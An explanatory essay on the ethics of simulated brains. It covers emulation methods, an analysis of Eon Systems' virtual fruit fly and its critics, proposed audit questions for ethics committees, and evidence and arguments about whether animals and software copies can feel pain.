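# The moral status and protection of simulated animal and human minds

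## Simulated brains and the questions they raise

Neuroscientists build software models of nervous systems, some of a single circuit and some of an entire brain. A detailed enough model might have a mind, and that mind might be able to suffer. Philosophers have written about what people would owe such a mind since at least 2013.

The standard example is a mouse. Most people think it cruel to pinch a laboratory mouse's tail for no good reason, and *The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that the United Kingdom requires a licence for any project that experiments on living vertebrates. Now suppose the mouse is a program that copies one particular mouse's brain accurately enough to behave as that mouse would, and that it runs in a simulated body. When a researcher pinches its tail, it squeals and runs off.

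The example comes from Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher who used to run neural-network simulations, wrote that if pinching the real tail is cruel, then "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching the simulated one (quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*). This is a claim about the person who pinches. It could be true even if the program felt nothing, much as Kant thought that a man who kicks a dog shows himself to be cruel, whatever the dog's moral standing. Sandberg also told Live Science that if an emulated animal could suffer, people ought to avoid making it suffer where they can. Most of the debate is about this second claim, which concerns the mouse itself, and it depends on whether the program feels the pinch, which nobody yet knows how to establish.

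### How researchers would build an emulation

The basic method for simulating a brain is to scan it, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model. This has changed little since *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set it out. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which starts while the animal is still alive. Researchers record the activity of its neurons with implanted electrodes or with fluorescent proteins that light up when a cell is active. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the rest of the network responds. These recordings provide information that a wiring diagram lacks, such as how fast a cell fires and in what pattern.

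Researchers map the wiring after the animal has died, and the process destroys the brain. They preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map of which neuron connects to which is called a connectome. Electron microscope images show very little of the chemistry that affects how strongly one cell drives another, such as which transmitter a synapse uses or what receptors it has. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, may fill part of this gap. It swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it keeps molecular labels in place.

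Next, modellers write equations for the neurons. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models describe the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Both kinds contain adjustable numbers, at least hundreds for a single neuron with a few synapses, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Modellers tune these numbers until the model's activity resembles the recordings.

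The last step gives the model a simulated body and world. Simulated senses send signals to the model, and its output moves simulated muscles. Without this step, the model would have no tail to pinch. In software, the pinch is a pattern of input on the nerves that would run from the tail, and the squeal is a pattern of output.

Researchers do not yet know how much biology the model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of computation at the top to quantum interactions between molecules at the bottom. In an informal poll at the workshop behind their roadmap, most participants chose a level between the fourth, a network of neurons with realistic firing, and the sixth, which also tracks the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals inside the cells. Whole brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale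 separation, which is that at some level, the fine detail below stops affecting what happens above. Computers have this property, so a person can emulate an old computer by reproducing its logic and ignoring the currents in its wires. If brains have no such level, whole brain emulation is probably infeasible. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still count identifying the necessary biological details among the central unsolved problems.

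To emulate a brain, builders need to know its parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another, but they do not need a theory of the whole. Sandberg and Bostrom say that people could learn everything about the components without gaining any insight into how they produce consciousness. This matters for ethics because a team could finish a working emulation of a mouse and know no more than before about whether it feels anything.

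### Emulation and looser simulation

A simulation, in the broad sense, is any software model of a nervous system, however partial or simplified. An emulation is a simulation that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Technical writers often use "simulation" more narrowly, for a model that gets the outward results right by whatever means, and they contrast it with emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom put the contrast formally. Suppose a brain has a state $x(t)$ at time $t$, and

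$$x(t+1)=f(I,x(t)), \qquad O(t)=g(x(t)),$$

so that its next state depends on its present state and its input $I$, and its output $O$ depends on its present state. A program has a state $X(t)$ of its own, with rules $F$ and $G$ in place of $f$ and $g$. The program simulates the brain, in the narrow sense, if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if $F=f$ as well, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The inner steps then match, and the agreement in output is no accident of how $G$ happens to translate states into behaviour.

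Sandberg and Bostrom admit that the definition is too strict if taken literally. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy behaves differently from the original. They therefore require only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model behaves in a way the original might well have behaved.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. Train a language model on everything a person wrote in her diary and it may imitate her style and opinions very well. Ask it about a childhood memory that she never wrote down, and it will most likely invent one. An emulation of her brain would find the memory, or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to pin down the brain that produced it. (In the broad sense the diary model is not even a simulation, since it models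 a text and no nervous system.)

A simulation's fidelity is how much of the original's structure, dynamics and behaviour it reproduces, and there is a wide range between the diary model and the perfect copy. Early models will probably be hard to classify. Schons expects the first successful ones to pool data from many animals, so they won't copy any particular individual. On a strict definition, a generic mouse of this kind is not an emulation. That may matter for questions of identity, such as whether a pet has survived, but it is hard to see why it should affect whether the simulated mouse feels pain when its tail is pinched.

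### Sentience, moral patients and moral status

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* reports that the philosopher Jonathan Birch uses the word in roughly this way. A thermostat is not sentient in this sense because it responds to heat, presumably without experiencing anything. We can at least imagine a mind that sees colours but whose experiences never feel good or bad, and it would not be sentient either.

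Behaviour alone does not establish sentience. Sandberg and Bostrom define levels of success for emulations, the fifth of which is a model that acts more like one particular animal or person than like any other. They list the production of real subjective experience separately, as a "mind emulation", but do not examine it because they consider it too poorly understood. An emulated mouse could therefore pass every test they do examine without being shown to be sentient.

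A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. *The Interests of Digital Minds* gives the example of a dog whose owner dislikes it and gives a visitor permission to kick it. A visitor who does so has not wronged the owner, but he has still done something wrong because he has harmed the dog. Kicking a chair with its owner's permission would wrong nobody. Many writers follow Jeremy Bentham in holding that the ability to suffer makes an animal a moral patient. Others think that having goals might be enough, so a being could be a moral patient without being sentient.

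Moral status is the standing that a moral patient has. On some views it comes in degrees, so that a mouse has some, a dog perhaps more, and a human full moral status, which includes strong rights against being killed or used. Other philosophers deny this and say that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. Both sides can agree that a simulated mouse's pain counts for something when its tail is pinched, but their disagreement matters a great deal to whether deleting the mouse is anything like killing a person.

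### The source brain and the mind that results

A simulated mind can be described by the species whose brain its makers modelled or by what the mind can do, and these descriptions are easy to confuse. A human-like mind has the capacities of a typical human, such as language, planning and a sense of its own life. An animal-like mind has capacities in the range of non-human animals, whatever brain its makers modelled it on.

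The ethical literature itself conflates the two. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) describes his animal cases as simulated minds with much more limited cognitive capacities than an average human's, and gives emulations of a cat or a dog as examples. This is harmless if the emulation is complete and accurate, because a good copy of a cat's brain should have a cat's capacities. But nobody has made such an emulation of any animal with a brain, and the capacities of existing models differ from those of their source species.

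Size is part of the reason. Sandberg and Bostrom give the neuron count for the roundworm *C. elegans*, and Schons gives the others:

| Animal | Neurons | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | about 460 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 500 |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 |

Each step from worm to fly to mouse to human multiplies the number of neurons by several hundred or more, so researchers model the smaller brains first. Models already cover every neuron in the worm and the fly, and in early 2026 a demonstration used a fly's complete wiring to drive a simulated body. For the mouse, researchers have modeled only regions of the brain, such as 50,000 neurons from a column of the visual cortex. Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, but says the human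 date could slip by twenty to fifty years.

A high neuron count does not make a human-like mind, however. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. They had no wiring diagram, so, as Schons describes it, they extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's own brain, at a resolution about a million times coarser than the width of a cell. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The model ran for five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of natural speed, or about ten hours of computing. Although it was based on a human brain, nothing in this description gives a reason to expect it to use language, make plans or even have the abilities of a mouse.

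Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations of single parts, such as a retina or a circuit in the visual cortex. An ethics committee that classified emulations only by species would give a perfect emulation of a human retina more protection than a complete emulation of a mouse. Yet the retina would be only part of an eye, while the mouse emulation would include the systems by which a mouse learns, gets hungry and becomes frightened.

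The moral status of damaged copies is harder to judge. Sandberg warned in Live Science that flawed early scans of human brains might produce brain-damaged emulations, whom their makers would have a duty to look after. Such a mind might have lost its language and most of its memories, and its capacities might be closer to an animal's. Some people will feel that its human origin still matters, as it does for a human being with a severe brain injury. Chomanski considers a possibility compatible with this view, that a simulated mind inherits the moral status of whoever supplied the brain. The source species may therefore matter morally in its own right, but that needs an argument, and evidence about what a mind can suffer has to come from its capacities.

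### Where the debate comes from

The 2008 roadmap grew out of a workshop held in May 2007 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Participants discussed microscopes, computing power and models of neurons. They left out ethics, personal identity and the theory of mind because they thought a better understanding of the brain should come first.

Sandberg returned to the ethical question the workshop had left out. He told Live Science that it struck him one evening when he switched off his office computer and realised that he was deleting a neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was treading on, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about. His 2014 paper covers animal and human emulations and proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. It also contains what he calls the principle of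 assuming the most, quoted by BioEdge, which is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A year later, in a talk called *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, he pointed out that many people hope simulations will replace animal experiments. The worry that simulations raise the same ethical problem grows as they become better replacements.

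Before 2022, critics mostly feared that researchers would create suffering on a huge scale without noticing. That year, Chomanski argued that even if researchers could prevent this, a simulated mind would still be at the mercy of whoever controlled its hardware.

Engineers still leave ethics and consciousness to others, as they did in the earlier roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues do the same in their report, where they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

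### The decisions, in order

Researchers, ethics committees and legislators deciding how to treat a simulated mind face several questions. The order of these questions matters, because the answer to one can make a later one unnecessary.

1. What does the simulation reproduce? A patch of visual cortex and a whole mouse with a body call for different treatment, and the name of a project may not reveal which of them it has built.
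2. Might it feel anything? A human-like mind can at least say that it is in pain, for whatever the statement is worth as evidence. An animal-like mind cannot.
3. If it might, how much does it count? Part of the answer is its welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst it can feel, compared with a human's.
4. How vulnerable would it be, and should anyone create it at all? Vulnerability here means dependence on others who may choose to withhold what one needs.
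5. Once it is running, what does it need? Keeping it free of pain may not be enough.
6. When may its keepers pause, copy or delete it? They can store a snapshot, a saved state from which they can restart or copy the mind, and no keeper of real mice has ever had that option.
7. What level of protection should it have, given the answers so far and the doubts that remain about them?
8. Who enforces that protection? A human-like mind might bring its own complaint. For an animal-like one, somebody else has to.

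## Checking what a simulation reproduces

Unlike a real mouse, a simulated mouse has only what its makers put in, and the label "mouse" gives little idea of what that was. One simulated mouse might be a wiring diagram with identical cells, and another might be a creature that gets hungry and learns to avoid the researcher's hand. So an ethics committee's first job is to go through the model part by part.

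In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that hopes to emulate human brains one day, showed a virtual fly. The fly is a good model to practise on because the company made large claims for it and then published a fairly frank description of how it works.

### Eon's virtual fly

Eon's video shows a simulated fly walking across sand, wiping dust from its antennae and eating banana. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced the fly in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), calling it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He also wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that Eon takes the possibility that it has experiences seriously and wants to give it a rich environment. When The Verge asked him whether he stood by the claim, he went further, saying that Eon and its collaborators think the fly is conscious in a limited sense because it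 can smell, see and taste (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*).

The fly's brain is a model that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They started from the connectome of an adult fruit fly and made every neuron the same simple threshold type, with a voltage that leaks back towards a resting value between inputs and resets after the neuron fires. When neuron $j$ fires, the voltage of neuron $i$ shifts by

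$$w_{ij}=W_{\text{syn}}\,s_j\,A_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, and $s_j$ is $+1$ if $j$ excites other neurons and $-1$ if it inhibits them. $W_{\text{syn}}$ is a single number for the whole brain, and it was the only one the modellers were free to adjust. Eon's version has about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections.

The body is a separate program called NeuroMechFly, which another group built from an X-ray scan of a different fly. It has 87 joints and runs in a physics engine. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company connected it to the brain model. When the simulated fly's foot touches sugar, the program activates the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model and lets the activity spread for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon picked by hand. DNa01 and DNa02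 steer the fly, oDN1 sets its forward speed, and a motor neuron called MN9 starts it feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain to the body. The signals go to controllers trained to imitate how real flies walk, which convert them into movements of the six legs. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats.

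Eon is open about the shortcuts. The simulated neurons have no branches and no variety of ion channels. Hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing. Eon chose by hand how strongly each neuron's firing should turn the body or speed it up. Another model supplies vision, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. This weakens Andregg's remark that the fly can see. In the brain model, neurons that detect a looming object activate escape neurons, but the body has no escape behaviour to perform. Andregg also says that the fly cannot form long-term memories.

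### How much of the work the brain model does

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published about two weeks after the video, objects that a viewer cannot tell whether the brain model matters. The controllers can already produce walking, grooming and feeding, so anything that switches on the right one at the right moment will make the simulation look like a fly. Three rules would be enough: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Eon's fly has none of the about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, that turn the brain's commands into leg movements in a living fly.

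A virtual fly can also move in a lifelike way without a model of a fly's brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024) describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network, which researchers trained on recordings of real flies. To demonstrate the same point, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team attached a simulation of the roundworm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The resulting "digital sphinx" walked. Eon says it set its own translation by hand instead of training a network. Still, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter, for *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected to the fly body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Philip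 Shiu, who led the work on the brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, did not entirely disagree, saying that the fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* recounts a similar disappointment for a hobbyist who rebuilt part of the system on a laptop in three days. The fly shuffled forward because the program was directly stimulating P9, a neuron that commands forward walking, although it had seemed to be responding to sugar. It is hard to check whether the same is true of Eon's video, because Eon published the code for the brain but not the code that connects it to the body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes.

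The evidence for the brain model on its own is much better. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the feeding neuron MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the response depended on the real wiring. They also tested the model against living flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of 106 types of neuron from the feeding region would make a fly extend its proboscis. When they activated each type with light in real flies, 10 of those 11 produced the extension, as did 4 of the other 95.

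Ten out of eleven is 91%, which may be where Andregg's figure comes from, although Eon's technical post does not explain it. If so, the figure measures how well the model picks out neurons that make a real fly stick out its proboscis, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, compares the virtual body to a filter that turns noisy signals into neat steps. Its article *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes examining the brain model directly, to check whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, even when the fly is doing nothing in particular. This also matters for welfare, because the virtual body could hide distress. If activity like panic spread through the brain model, the body would have no way to show it, and the fly would still look calm.

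A model of a human brain could mislead people in the same way, and more persuasively. If its makers connected a crude brain model to a ready-made speech generator, much as Eon connected its fly model to walking controllers, the combined system might talk fluently about being in pain regardless of what the brain model was doing.

### Gaps that matter for welfare

Every model leaves things out, and an auditor needs some way to record what. Zanichelli and colleagues offer a set of scales that run from pure simulation towards emulation. Applied to Eon's description of its fly, they give roughly this result:

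| Feature | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale | Eon's fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete, verified connectome | Near the top |
| Coverage | Small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Whole brain, no nerve cord |
| Cell types | One | Many, perhaps including cells other than neurons | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None | Connections grow and disappear | None |
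| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Timing | No concept of time | Microseconds | Fast enough for individual spikes |

An average of these scores would be useless to an ethics committee, because some gaps matter more than others to whether the fly could be badly off.

A living fly's response to sugar depends on how recently it has eaten. The virtual fly has no such state, so it cannot go hungry or benefit from being fed. It also lacks tiredness and any fear that outlasts the threat. In the 2024 brain model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it. If that is still true of Eon's version, the simulated brain has no activity between stimuli. Such a creature could perhaps have a brief unpleasant experience, but it is hard to see how it could have a prolonged one.

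The silence also causes errors. In living flies, activating a cell type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, apparently because Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory neuron that otherwise suppresses the cells that drive feeding. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect, and the model predicts that the proboscis will not extend.

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how whole circuits respond. The model leaves them out, and Shiu and colleagues suspected that this was why it got another cell type, Usnea, wrong. In Usnea cells, they disabled a gene that living flies need to make signalling peptides, and the result resembled switching the cells off. So even a simple feeding reflex may depend on chemistry that the wiring diagram does not record. In humans, such chemicals are involved in mood, craving and pain relief, so their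 absence from the model is one of the better reasons to doubt that the simulated fly has good or bad feelings.

A lack of learning limits the harms that can develop over time, since an animal that remembers nothing cannot come to dread the researcher's hand. It is weaker evidence that the animal isn't suffering now, because people with severe amnesia still feel pain.

The missing nerve cord matters more for sensation than for movement. A paralysed person can suffer, so using a trained controller to move the legs is little evidence for or against suffering. But the cord also carries signals from the body to the brain, and without it, signals of an injury may have no way to reach the model's brain. Researchers have since filled this gap in the data with a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, which covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's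 *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

By September 2026 people were using the new map to make virtual flies play video games, and some onlookers worried that the flies were being tortured. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had practised on a single track and barely used its eyes. Mineault also states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. These gaps make his claim plausible but don't prove it, and whether real flies are sentient is itself disputed.

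Collins (2018) argued in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* that an insect emulation would need biologically realistic neurons, accurate wiring and a rough simulation of the rest of the insect's physiology. A model built this way would have a body that could run short of what it needs, and it would be a much stronger candidate for protection than Eon's fly, even if the two looked the same on video.

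### Worms, fish and mice

The roundworm's wiring was published in 1986, but researchers still cannot reproduce everything the animal does. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the worm cannot respond to what it touches. BAAIWorm, from 2024, sends signals in both directions and reproduces a worm's zigzag path. Real worms also learn to associate smells with food or harm.

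An experiment on living worms helps explain why progress is slow. Researchers activated neurons one at a time with light and measured how the signal spread, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring would not predict, because neurons also communicate by chemicals that travel outside the synapses. A fly simulation built from wiring alone could miss similar signals.

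Zebrafish larvae are good subjects because researchers can record activity across about 80% of the brain at once, more than in any of the other animals. Several groups have also imaged the whole brain finely enough to see its synapses, but are still tracing the connections. Most zebrafish models cover particular circuits, such as the one that holds the eyes steady. A few have bodies and reproduce the larva's habit of swimming along with a moving scene.

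The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly are three to eight years away. Before Eon's video, many fly neuroscientists thought that uploading a fly was probably decades away.

The Allen Institute reports a 230,000-neuron model of a column of mouse visual cortex. In late 2025, a team that included its researchers ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model does not include the hypothalamus and brainstem, which control hunger, breathing and arousal.

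Eon plans to emulate a complete mouse brain within two years, but researchers cited by the McGovern Institute at MIT expect that mapping the wiring alone will take another 10 to 15 years. Schons reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that the imaging would cost \$200–300 million and that paying people to correct the tracing would cost \$7–21 billion, though Zanichelli and colleagues say that better software has since cut the cost of correction sharply. If Eon announces an emulated mouse brain on schedule, a committee should expect large parts of it to be guesswork and should ask which parts those are.

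### CyberChild

As the Fudan simulation showed, a human-sized neuron count guarantees little about what a simulation reproduces. Years earlier, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran an even larger model, with 100 billion neurons. Its connections were random, and the program regenerated them each time it needed them, so the model didn't resemble any particular brain.

CyberChild, a simulated infant that the biophysicist Rodney Cotterill built in the early 2000s, is at the other extreme. It had just 21 neurons in each of its many brain regions, which Cotterill connected into a fairly complex network. According to Sandberg's 2014 paper, the infant also had a body with a stomach and a blood-sugar level. It could cry, needed someone to give it milk, and died if its blood sugar fell too far.

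CyberChild therefore has several things that Eon's fly lacks, including hunger and a way to express it, despite having a tiny fraction of the fly's neurons. This doesn't show that it suffered. A few dozen neurons per region may be far too few for any feeling, and a programmer could add crying to a system as simple as a thermostat. But a rule that exempted every model below some number of neurons would automatically exempt CyberChild while making Izhikevich's random network a priority. CyberChild represents a human infant, but it has no language and makes no plans, so any mind it has is animal-like.

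### Questions to ask of any model

There is no agreed standard for this kind of audit. Eon said in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is, but it did not appear to have published it by early October. In the meantime, a committee could ask the makers of any model the following questions.

1. **Where did the wiring come from?** It may come from one animal, from several, or from statistical guesses. If the brain was a human's, ask whether the model could contain that person's memories.
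2. **What is missing?** The makers should name the absent parts of the nervous system and body. "Whole brain" can mean 90% of the neurons, which is the threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues use, and the other 10% might include the parts that matter most.
3. **What happens when nothing stimulates it?** A model that falls silent is different from one whose activity carries on.
4. **Does it have needs?** Find out whether anything in it can run low, such as energy or sleep, and whether a shortage changes how it responds.
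5. **Which neuromodulators does it include?** The answer should cover what each one does in the model, since a variable named "dopamine" may do very little.
6. **Can it learn?** If so, ask how long the changes last and whether restarting the program erases them.
7. **Can harm reach it?** List the inputs that would signal injury or threat in the living animal, and trace what they activate.
8. **What produces the behaviour?** Replace the brain model with a random network or a short script. If the simulated animal carries on as before, its behaviour is no evidence about the brain model. For a model that talks, do the same with whatever generates the speech.
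9. **Does the activity inside match a living brain's?** This requires recordings that the makers did not use to tune the model. They are scarce for mice and scarcer for humans, because researchers can record human neurons only in clinical settings and only in very small areas.
10. **Can anyone else check?** Without the code that connects brain to body, outsiders have to take the answers to most of the other questions on trust.

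## Judging whether a simulated mind can feel

A committee that has audited a simulated mouse knows what the model contains, but it still has to judge whether the mouse feels anything when a researcher pinches its tail. That depends on whether real mice feel pain and, if they do, whether a software copy would feel it too. Laboratory experiments help answer the first question, but the second is mostly philosophical so far.

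### Pain in living animals

Almost any animal will pull away from something that damages it. Biologists call the detection of harmful stimuli nociception, and it can happen without any feeling. Pain is the unpleasant experience that often goes with it. Animals can't describe their pain, so researchers look for signs of it in behaviour and the nervous system. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an injured dog that winces, limps, licks the wound, avoids the place where it got hurt and seeks out painkillers. Together these signs make it very likely that the dog is in pain, though they don't prove it.

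Few scientists still doubt that mammals can feel. *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) describes "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It calls ignoring that possibility irresponsible when making decisions that affect the animal. The declaration states the expert opinion of philosophers and scientists and offers no new evidence, and some researchers thought it went too far. It also covers conscious experience of any kind, which is broader than the capacity to feel good or bad.

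The most widely used test for pain in invertebrates has eight criteria, which Birch and others drew up in 2021 to assess octopuses and crabs for the British government. The right-hand column below extends them to simulations.

| Criterion | Evidence in a living animal | What a simulation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Cells that respond to harmful stimuli | Inputs that stand for those cells |
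| Integrative brain regions | Regions that combine several senses | The same regions, wired correctly |
| Integrated nociception | Pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Those pathways, including any that run through a nerve cord |
| Analgesia | Drugs or the body's own chemicals change the response to harm | Neuromodulators that affect the circuits |
| Motivational trade-offs | The animal puts up with harm for a large enough reward | Needs that compete with avoiding harm |
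| Flexible self-protection | It tends or guards the injured spot | A sense of where the injury is, and movements that the brain model controls |
| Associative learning | It learns what predicts harm, or new ways to avoid it | Connections that change with experience |
| Analgesia preference | When injured, it seeks out painkillers | Both learning and drug effects |

*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the criteria to six orders of insects, drawing on more than 300 studies. Adult flies and cockroaches met six of the eight criteria, and adult bees, wasps and ants met four. No adult insect had clearly failed a criterion, though many of the experiments had not been done. Eon's virtual fly, which lacks neuromodulators, hunger and learning, could probably meet no more than the first three.

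Some of the better evidence comes from bumblebees. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) offered each bee two feeders of one colour with a 40% sugar solution and two of another colour with a solution of between 10% and 40%, depending on the group. After the bees had fed from all four, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C. When all the feeders had equally strong sugar, the share of feeding at the heated pair fell from 50% to 30%. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more willing the bees were to put up with the heat. As the experiment went on, the bees also landed less often on feeders without feeding, which suggests that they had learned the colours or positions and no longer had to test each feeder. A simple reflex cannot explain a choice based on memory, so the trade-off must involve the brain.

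In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) tested a claim sceptics used to make, that insects ignore their injuries. They touched one antenna of each bee in one group with a probe at 65 °C, did the same to a second group with an unheated probe, and left a third group alone. In the next two minutes, bees touched with the hot probe groomed that antenna for 6.7 seconds on average and the other for 0.8. Bees touched with the unheated probe groomed for 1.2 and 0.6 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. But the effect of heat was brief. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed a touched antenna more than an untouched one whether or not the probe had been hot. By the researchers' count, bees now meet five criteria.

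*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (Mason and Lavery, 2022) looks at subjects that presumably feel nothing, such as plants, spinal cords cut off from the brain and people who are unaware. These can withdraw from harm, tell stimuli apart and react less after a painkiller. So the calming effect of a drug on a simulated mouse is poor evidence of pain by itself. The bees' weighing of two remembered options seems to be stronger evidence, but nobody has shown that it requires feeling.

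The evidence against insect pain is weak too. In one experiment, injured honeybees took no more morphine than healthy ones, but as Crump and colleagues note, insects lack the opioid receptors that detect morphine. In Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, a philosopher worries that he has been too willing to give insects the benefit of the doubt, but says that the more he studied the science, the less he trusted any theory that would rule out insect consciousness.

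Roundworms are a weaker case. They pull away from heat, and some mutations affecting signalling between neurons weaken this response, but *Advancing Pain Understanding and Drug Discovery* cautions against equating it with human pain. Worms can also trade one stimulus off against another, though Gibbons and colleagues note that earlier experiments on invertebrates relied on what the animals were sensing at the time, not on memory. Worms have only 302 neurons and arguably no brain region that integrates the senses. Their wiring diagram is complete, so the lack of such a region would not be due to missing data.

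### Whether a copy would keep the feeling

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes an animal guard the wound, avoid its cause and learn from the injury. The material doesn't matter, so a program with a state that played the same role would be in pain. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively accept a view of this kind and conclude that accurate enough emulations of human brains would be conscious.

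In the best-known argument that a simulated mind can feel, a woman has a toothache, and a surgeon replaces one of her neurons with a tiny chip that receives and sends the same signals at the same times. The surgeon then replaces the rest one by one, until no living neurons are left. Each chip does what its neuron did, so the woman behaves exactly as she would have without the surgery. If someone asks whether her tooth still hurts, she says yes.

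If her pain vanished all at once, a single neuron made the difference between agony and nothing. If it faded gradually, then at some point she felt only a faint ache while insisting, sincerely and clear-headedly, that it was agony. The philosopher David Chalmers, who developed the argument in the 1990s, found both options so implausible that he concluded her pain would remain. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* describes a version in which the patient is unconscious during the operation and can't tell on waking which kind of neurons she has.

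A critic can reply that the patient can't tell whether she still feels pain, because the surgeon has also replaced whatever she uses to check on her own feelings. The chips would make her give the same answer even if the pain had gone. The argument also assumes that a chip can do everything relevant that a neuron does, including releasing and responding to chemicals. And a head full of chips still has a separate physical part for each neuron, whereas an emulation is a program that may run on a few processors, each computing thousands of neurons in turn. Someone could therefore accept that a person with a brain made of chips feels pain and still deny that an emulation does.

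A mouse never says that its tail hurts, so if its pain faded when half its brain was replaced, it would not be making absurdly false reports. But if a human's pain survives the change of material, it is hard to see why a mouse's would not.

### Objections from chemistry, life and hardware

Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that whether a simulated mind can feel depends on which theory of consciousness is true. According to the higher-order thought theory, a feeling is conscious when its owner has a thought about it. According to the global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when many other processes can use it, such as reasoning, speech and movement. Both theories define consciousness by what a mental state does, so both allow for a simulated mind to be conscious. They may differ about animals, since a mouse could have a workspace without thoughts about its own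 feelings.

The third theory Mandelbaum discusses, the biological theory, ties consciousness to the electrical and chemical processes of living neurons. Ned Block, its leading defender, draws on an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve letters. If a cue then picks out one row, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve, even though most of the letters never became available to report. If he is right, a perception can be conscious without being available to the rest of the mind, and the workspace theory is false. But others dispute his reading of the experiment, and refuting the workspace theory would not refute all other functional theories.

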